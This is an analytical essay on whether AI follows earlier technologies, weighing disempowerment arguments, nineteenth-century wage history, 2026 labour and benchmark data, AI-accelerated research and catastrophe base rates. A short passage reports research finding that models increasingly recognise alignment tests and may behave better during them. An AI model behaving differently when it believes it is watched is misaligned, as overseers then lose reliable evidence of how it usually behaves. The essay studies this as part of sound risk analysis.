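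Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would take a rise in the corporate share towards those oil shares as a sign that the curse was taking hold. However, Norway has excellent public services and was a democracy long before it found oil. A rise would therefore show that a government depended less on its people's taxes, but not that it had stopped serving them.

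People who expect continuity doubt that human labour will become unnecessary. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that much of the economy is physical, and that replacing all of it would require machines to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. Past technologies also created new tasks, from operating telephones to designing software. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic while a person decides which sum to do, but AI can increasingly do both.

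A different reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but not that people would lose control of the economy. People would still own the capital, and they could tax whatever AI systems earned. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. If AI triples output to 300 and ends all wages, a 20% tax would raise 60 units, enough to replace all the lost wages.

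The reply still expects power to become concentrated among capital owners, executives and officials. It argues only that those few would keep control, because they could coordinate and get honest advice from AI systems that did what their users wanted. It estimates that, in a world with such systems, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it supports the technology rule much less, because most people own little capital and would depend on the goodwill of those who own a lot.

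Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people threatened by new technology have often organised against it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolts, but they expect all of these to lose force as labour loses value. Much therefore depends on whether people who expect to lose their jobs strike while their employers still need them, because they can't strike once they have been replaced. Jedlička's argument suggests that early resistance is more likely, but it also implies that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

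### Whether being needed was ever enough

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that technology's good record never followed automatically from people being useful. They say it also depended on what the machines did and on whether workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains.

Their main example is British cotton. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, and 300 by about 1795. Many spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people could learn easily and do at home. The economist David Ricardo concluded that machinery was good for workers, and told Parliament in 1819 that it didn't reduce the demand for labour.

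By then power looms were spreading. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, one power loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 weavers working at home. Handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 in 1820. This time no other trade was growing fast enough to take them in. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book withdrawing his earlier view. That view had been a reasonable inference from spinning, but he had missed that it depended on another trade absorbing the displaced workers.

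Wages don't always follow productivity, though economists often expect them to. A wage depends on what one more worker would add, which can fall while average output per worker rises. Suppose ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day, and the owner buys a machine that makes 2,000 with a single attendant. Output per worker rises from 100 loaves to 2,000, but a second attendant would add no bread, so the owner has no reason to raise pay to attract one. Workers gain if cheap bread creates jobs elsewhere, or if the machine creates new tasks that need people.

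Even then, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, workers need bargaining power. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. They say new tasks and prosperity spread mostly after about 1850. Their view leaves more room for policy than the gloomiest parts of *The Intelligence Curse*, since companies could design AI to help nurses or technicians do harder work and governments could strengthen workers' rights. But it doesn't support the idea that allowing a technology by default is enough to make it beneficial.

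Robert Allen's national figures for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose 46% and real wages rose 12%, are the best-known evidence that workers missed out. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and wages rose 123%. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) estimates that profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Allen argues that new machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and that owners invested those profits until the supply of capital caught up and wages began to rise with output. His model contains no unions or voting reforms, so his figures don't by themselves show that worker power ended the pause.

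Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures. He corrects the rise in output per worker from 46% to 39%, and notes that the wage index Allen actually used rose by 18%. Two other indexes show rises of 35% and 46.5%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

He also finds that labour's share of national income didn't fall. It was about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, while profits grew at the expense of rent paid to landowners. This is compatible with slow growth in living standards because the prices of British manufactures fell relative to the prices of what workers bought. If a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, the weaver can't buy any more bread, but the employer must sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. Labour can therefore keep its share of national income even if workers can't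 buy much more.

Crafts adds that Britain's population was growing quickly. If wages had responded to population growth as they did in earlier centuries, the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Instead, real wages rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820. He concludes that the period was mainly one of slow productivity growth and is not a precedent for the fear that AI will shift income from workers to owners.

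If Crafts is right, critics of the technology rule lose a favourite example. But its defenders can't use the same period as evidence that people will come safely through a fast technology that replaces them, because productivity grew by less than half a percent a year and labour kept its share of income. Critics can also still cite the collapse of weavers' wages, which happened whichever national figures are correct.

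### Whether institutions have time to adapt

Britain responded to the damage, but its remedies came more than a decade after the harm, even though the industrial revolution was slow. Weavers' pay had collapsed by 1820. Parliament gave industrial cities such as Manchester seats in 1832, passed a child-labour law with factory inspectors in 1833, and in the 1840s repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive.

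Critics fear that AI will leave society less time to adapt than earlier technologies did. Kulveit and colleagues describe "governance gaps" that could also speed up the replacement of workers. A company that hires a clerk must obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social contributions, while an AI system doing the same work carries few equivalent costs. If the two cost the same before these obligations, the company has a reason to choose the AI even if it is no better at the job.

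Habits and social norms also take time to adapt. People took decades to learn to handle spam, online propaganda and addictive social media, and many still struggle. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance "cultural antibodies". They expect AI to produce more persuasive versions of these, possibly faster than people can learn to resist them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations will adopt AI over decades, however fast laboratories develop it. Steam, for example, produced large gains only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt's first patent. Kishtainy adds that governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century. But he also notes that computers raised productivity much faster than steam did, and that AI may be faster still.

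Time also helps only if governments use it. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that even measures with support on both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency rules and protection for safety researchers, had produced no concrete federal action in the United States. They blame procedures and veto points that have built up over decades. This is a problem for their position, because even a slow technology could change faster than the government responds to it.

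### Whether harm shows early and can be undone

The rule that technology is net positive relies on people correcting failures through trial and error. This works well when failures are visible and local, and leave enough people able to fix the problem. For example, a boiler explosion can kill people in one town and lead inspectors to check boilers elsewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of influence would be hard to notice. People might get richer every year from investments or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy produced, and ordinary statistics would show a boom. By the time living standards fell, people might have lost the wages, strikes and votes they would need to regain control, which is why the paper calls the loss effectively irreversible.

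*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the slow pace. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual one would let people study the problem as it developed and use capable AI to help solve it. This is a strong reply if people are measuring the right thing. Income would be a poor guide, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking more direct signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

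Deliberate attacks would be easier to notice, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society can become resilient to them. When the internet let teenagers bring down major websites, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes, and governments didn't ban access to computers. Tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

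Kapoor and Narayanan would defend against biological attacks mainly at the steps after an attacker gets information from an AI. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests.

The internet precedent is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it included a period when attackers had a clear advantage. That period was tolerable because a company can usually restore its computers and reopen. Nobody can recall a contagious disease once it has spread, so a similar period while defenders learn could do far more harm.

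### Whether people direct the tool

A printing press can spread a terrible idea, but a person has to choose the idea and other people have to believe it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies all left such judgments to people, and that AI is the first that could replace human judgment in all its cultural roles. AI systems could write the news, choose which stories people see, and increasingly produce material for other AI systems to read.

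A movement that ruined its followers used to lose them, or lose out to healthier rivals, which limited how harmful its ideas could become. An idea that machines can spread by themselves has no such limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, but the pattern survived partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

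Competition would push businesses and governments to delegate decisions to AI. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investments or suppliers, a company that insists on human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Each manager could have good reason to delegate, but together they could create an economy that nobody directs.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this view. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control without any technical breakthrough, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of most people's jobs. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, likewise says that technology opens a door but people must decide whether to walk through it. That description fits the weapons Roland studied, since a gun doesn't choose its target, but it is less apt if an AI system makes the later decisions about which options to pursue.

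*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether delegating decisions to AI would be bad at all. People are often selfish and badly informed, so an AI that understood their interests and pursued them faithfully might give them more effective control over their lives. Letting a surgeon operate isn't a worrying loss of control, but a patient can choose another surgeon and find out how earlier operations went. The argument depends on AI systems reliably pursuing what their users want, and on users being able to tell when they don't. If either condition fails, competition would push people to hand decisions to systems they had no good reason to trust.

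### Normal in its economics, abnormal in its risks

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI resembles earlier technologies in some of these respects but not in others. In May, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. He also noted that bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and poor early safety were normal for a new technology. He called the essay that made this case one of the best pieces of writing about AI.

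He was much more worried about the risks. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he pointed to cyberattacks, biological weapons, and abilities that surprise even the companies building the systems. He also described the argument that self-improving AI could rapidly develop dangerous new abilities. He wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He concluded that AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

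The two halves of this view are compatible because the four conditions can fail separately. Employers may still need workers, and offices may take decades to reorganise, while a small group could use the same AI for an attack within days. Good employment figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is safe. A dangerous new ability to find software flaws is likewise little help in predicting whether accountants will keep their jobs.

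Kapoor and Narayanan reply that broad restrictions would be burdensome and hard to enforce. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps limit where researchers can travel, and they would have to do the same for each new technology.

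They are more willing to accept modest measures, such as testing models before release, because even a few extra months could help defenders prepare. Thompson was vague about the restrictions he wanted, so the two sides may be closer on policy than their disagreement over the word "normal" suggests.

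## Whether those conditions are changing in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by December 2026 economists had four years of data on an economy where almost anyone could use a capable chatbot. Four years is short for a break test, because the usual tests can't date a change in the last few years of a record. But several of the conditions show up in monthly or quarterly statistics, and people can decide beforehand what reading would count against the rule that technology is net positive.

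### Whether employers still need people

If AI were making human work unnecessary, employment and real wages would fall while output kept growing, and the losses would spread from a few occupations to most. If AI is like earlier technologies, some occupations will shrink while others grow and hire the people who can't find work in the shrinking ones.

The low US unemployment rate, 4.0% in November 2026, is weaker evidence for the second account than it looks. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million in a year. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. People who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. With a labour force of about 170 million, the rate would have been roughly 4.6% if the million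 who left had stayed and found no work. That is an extreme assumption, and 4.6% is still fairly low. The Sahm rule had the opposite problem in 2024, when newcomers pushed unemployment up although employers weren't cutting jobs.

Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it. If so, the country is short of workers, the opposite of what the critics fear. But a shortage would normally push wages up faster than prices, and hourly wages had risen 3% in a year while prices rose 3.7%.

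Layoffs are a more direct sign of replacement, though the counts are poor. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, and estimated that building data centres had created 319,000 construction jobs. Those layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

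The difference between the two numbers does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *高盛AI报告* (2026), points out that the layoff figure includes only cases where the company publicly named AI, and that the construction jobs may disappear when the buildings are complete.

Companies have recently blamed AI less often. The October figure was only about 1,200, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins also doubts that AI explains all the cuts, since there is little evidence that it makes offices more productive. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. But the count leaves out companies that replace people by not filling vacancies. Layoffs also seem to do more damage than they used to in exposed occupations. Displaced workers in these jobs take about five weeks longer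 to find work, and those aged 35 and over are worst affected, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Whether workers' share of income has a new break

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

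A record low alone doesn't show a break, because a series that has been falling for decades will keep setting record lows without one. In June, CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reported the lowest share in almost 80 years, and newer data showed another record low by September. The share would have to fall faster than before to suggest that AI had changed something.

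The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has its own measure of the share, which gives higher percentages. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts it at 63.9% in early 2000, 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second. From early 2000 to early 2026, it fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year. In 2017, when AI could not have been replacing many office workers, BLS was already describing a long decline. Crosby mentions globalisation, gig work and weaker unions as possible causes.

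The latest fall, 0.9 points in a single quarter, is more than two years' worth at the old average pace. Corporate profits rose by about $401 billion that quarter, compared with $74 billion the quarter before. But quarterly figures vary a lot and agencies revise them, as the Canadian productivity data showed. Andrews's end-of-sample test could show whether a fall this large is unusual for the series, though a revision could easily reverse the result.

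The fall in workers' share of income mostly reflects an older decline. It may have sped up recently, but nobody can confirm that yet. Even a confirmed acceleration wouldn't show that AI was replacing people, because an investment boom can bring huge profits to companies that sell chips and computing power, which lowers workers' share of income even if no one loses a job.

### The fall in hiring of young workers

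A company can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone, so entry-level jobs should be affected first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have studied this since 2025 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. They summarise the latest version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

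They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and the researchers see no widespread job losses.

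A gap like this can appear without anyone being out of work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and then ten people who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The exposed occupations now employ 90 and the less exposed ones 110, a gap of 18%. Economies ordinarily absorb new technology this way, though it would still be bad news for people who had trained as programmers.

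Other details fit the idea that AI is causing the fall. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people use AI mostly to help with their work. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on skills learned through practice.

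The release of ChatGPT is a better break date than one picked by searching the data, but the Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates in 2022, and higher rates discourage hiring too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for exposure to interest rates and remote work, or when they leave out technology firms, and that it kept widening well after rates peaked.

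They acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences began before many people used generative AI. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the result points the same way but depends more on how they set up the analysis.

Other studies are divided. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the three researchers work, reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment. A June note from the lab (2026) describes two less supportive results. Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that sectors more exposed to AI had gained jobs. Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell right after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have started earlier after adjustment.

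The Johnston and Makridis result is compatible with the Stanford one, because a growing sector can still hire fewer beginners. The earlier trends are a more serious problem, because if hiring of young people in these occupations was already slowing, some of the gap would have opened without AI. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much. If the gap spread to experienced workers, that would be much stronger evidence that employers were starting to need people less.

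### Whether adoption is leaving time to adapt

According to the normal technology view, organisations adopt AI slowly no matter how fast it improves. If they went from using AI occasionally to running whole departments with it within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against this view. Slow growth in use while AI got much better would support it.

AI use is growing slowly so far. Census Bureau surveys put the share of US businesses using AI at 25%, though it is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. These surveys show how many people and firms use AI, but less about how much work it does. They count a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its accounts.

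Capability has grown much faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who originally did them. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score 13 months earlier, and about 21% for two other leading models.

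Even at 41%, a client who gave every project to AI would get an inferior result more than half the time, and would need someone to identify the inferior ones. Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because they come with a written brief and a clear end point.

Standard tests leave out some of this checking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked software project maintainers to judge AI-written code that had passed a well-known test. They would have rejected about half of it, according to a short research update published in METR's *Notes* in March 2026. METR is best known for measuring an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the task would take a person.

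*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR recently added. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but do worse when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

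A similar gap exists inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If a benchmark implied that an AI could handle a 33-hour task, OpenAI's data would imply about one hour.

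These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benchmarks run well ahead of practical use, but they are weaker evidence that adoption will stay slow. Suppose a firm will hand over its bookkeeping only to a system that gets 98% of accounts right. Models could improve rapidly for years, from 60% to 90% and beyond, and the firm still wouldn't use them. A small further improvement to 98% would then lead it to automate the whole task. If many firms have similar requirements, use could rise suddenly after a long period of little adoption.

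### How analysts look for breaks in AI progress

Governments and schools can plan for AI that improves at a steady pace, even a fast one. If progress sped up, they would have less time to prepare, and it would be even more worrying if AI were causing the speedup.

The research group Epoch AI looked for one in April 2026 by treating the question as a forecasting contest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures of progress, including METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each measure, the method works as follows:

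1. Fit eight candidate curves to the early models. They range from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date.
2. Use each curve to predict the scores of later models, up to a year ahead.
3. Add the next model to the data, refit the curves and predict again.
4. Choose the curve with the smallest average error at six months, then check whether removing any single model would change the winner.

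This guards against choosing a flexible curve just because it fits past data better, which it always does. Three of the four measures had accelerated. The winning curve for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models scored higher from the start and improved two to three times as fast.

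Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on an exact rate. The split is also open to the objection Hansen raised about the 1974 oil shock, because analysts knew reasoning models were important partly from seeing scores jump when those models arrived.

Progress on the fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming problems, had not accelerated. The measure allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for those conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Epoch warns that the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

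The scale of a measure can also create or hide a break in a trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger improvement. An AI that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up as its horizon entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down as it left.

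The long-run trend is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. These errors could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic apparent break came from data OpenAI published in November 2026. Companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to answer questions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. OpenAI measured it for 13 models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own code.

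In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the loss over time with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the right text was growing by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17%. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

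OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of thirteen models is small, and the steep line depends on the few that came after February. Part of the pattern might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected this, and that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can change the average. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the graph.

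If the break is real, OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The data fit this well. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anthropic's loss, which had kept falling during those years, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Catching up probably explains much of the break, though it doesn't rule out help from AI.

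According to Techkoll, neither of two general measures of capability, the Epoch index and METR's own index, has a matching change in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, which raises test scores without changing the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability.

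A break in pretraining loss is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to society, because even when better prediction brings better abilities, organisations still have to go through the slow stages of adoption that Narayanan described. But after a break, forecasts based on the old trend may underestimate how fast AI will improve, which matters for anyone planning safety tests or preparing for misuse.

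### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor set no threshold for their recursive self-improvement exception, but Anthropic has set one for itself. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

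Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an eleven-week investigation by METR staff at Anthropic that year. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Cotra thinks the threshold has been crossed, which is a reasonable reading, but the figures are very close to it. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

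Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up just because it got the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Further acceleration at Anthropic, with no new training method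 to explain it, would be better evidence of self-improvement.

The amount of code researchers produce is weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

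If research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much research. But if AI uses four lines where a person would have used one, the real increase in code is only twofold, and research grows by about 40%. Surveying the researchers isn't much more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and concluded that a staff survey was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

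Google DeepMind's results have been less dramatic. In October 2026, the company reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, but the company credited more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

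Both statements could be true. Suppose AI lets a laboratory run 50% more experiments, but each improvement now takes 50% more experiments to find. Progress continues at its old pace, but AI is still a major factor because progress would have slowed by a third without it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October report covered.

On speed, the October report deserves more weight than an executive's remark in an interview, because it relied on an index that DeepMind had tracked over time. The remark is harder to check, and every AI company has reasons to sound as if it is ahead. If AI has begun to accelerate DeepMind's research, the index should soon rise faster than its old trend.

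### Whether people still direct AI

People would be losing control if AI systems made a growing share of important decisions without anyone's approval. DeepMind's October report gives one of the few direct figures, which is that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A fall in that number would be an early sign of delegation, but a high number isn't proof of control, because a reviewer who approves everything provides no oversight.

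In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training.

Tests of whether AI systems behave well may also be getting less reliable. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 ability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour might behave better during it, which would make a run of good results weaker evidence of how the model usually behaves.

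### Which indicators would move first

If AI did begin to replace people on a large scale, the indicators would probably move in roughly this order:

| Indicator | When it would move |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During training, often months before a release |
| Scores on tests and freelance projects | Around the time of release |
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Once employers expect AI to do the work, before they dismiss anyone |
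| Share of firms using AI | Over several years, as ordinary firms adopt it |
| Unemployment | When job losses outpace new jobs, unless people stop looking for work |
| Workers' share of income | After wages or employment have fallen behind output, with revisions later still |

The early indicators would give more false alarms, since many laboratory gains may never affect employment. The late indicators are closer to what people care about, but by the time they moved, workers might already have lost the bargaining power they need to respond. Hiring of young workers is a useful compromise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the figures monthly and treats such groups as a leading indicator for the wider economy.

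Monthly updates don't provide twelve independent results a year, however, because most people employed in June were also employed in May. A gap that widens for three months may reflect a single event. Using the dashboard to warn of replacement would also require a way to distinguish it from people switching occupations. One option is to track the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who are employed. If that share holds steady while the gap widens, young people are probably finding other work. The critics' account becomes much more likely if the share falls as the gap widens and the gap also begins to appear among workers in their thirties.

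## Rare, irreversible harm and the burden of proof

People can use hiring figures and wage shares to detect harm that builds up over months or years, but not to foresee a disaster that can happen only once. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On the morning he kills it, the chicken has more evidence than ever that the man brings food.

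The chicken needed to know why the man was feeding it, and counting more meals would not have helped. If it had known, it would have seen each meal as a sign that it was getting closer to slaughter weight.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose every new technology has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that n technologies in a row cause none is

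(1 − p)^n

If p is larger than about 3/n, this chance is below 5%, so a clean record is good evidence that p is smaller than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 100 technologies without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk per technology is about 3%, at 95% confidence. The actual risk could be zero. But a risk of 2% would still produce a clean record of that length about 13% of the time, so the record alone couldn't rule it out.

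General-purpose technologies may be a better comparison for AI than a hundred ordinary inventions. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. For 24 cases, the rule of three gives a limit of 12.5%, and the exact figure is 11.7%. Even a count of 24 is generous, because nanotechnology had barely begun to affect society when they wrote.

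The record is also free of catastrophes only under a narrow definition. One of the 24 cases is the three-masted sailing ship, which carried smallpox and measles to the Americas, where epidemics killed most of the population. If that counts as a catastrophe, the record has one failure in 24, and the limit rises to 18%.

It is also doubtful that the 24 technologies are independent cases. Railways and iron steamships both used the steam engine, which is itself on the list, and the internet needed computers. If the 24 amount to only eight independent cases, the limit is 31%. A more basic problem is that all of them may have turned out well for the same reason, such as people's work remaining necessary. If so, the record is evidence only about technologies that leave that condition in place.

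The rule of three also doesn't account for people learning from each technology how to handle the next. This learning could make the 25th technology safer than the average of the first 24, so these doubts don't all make AI look more dangerous.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

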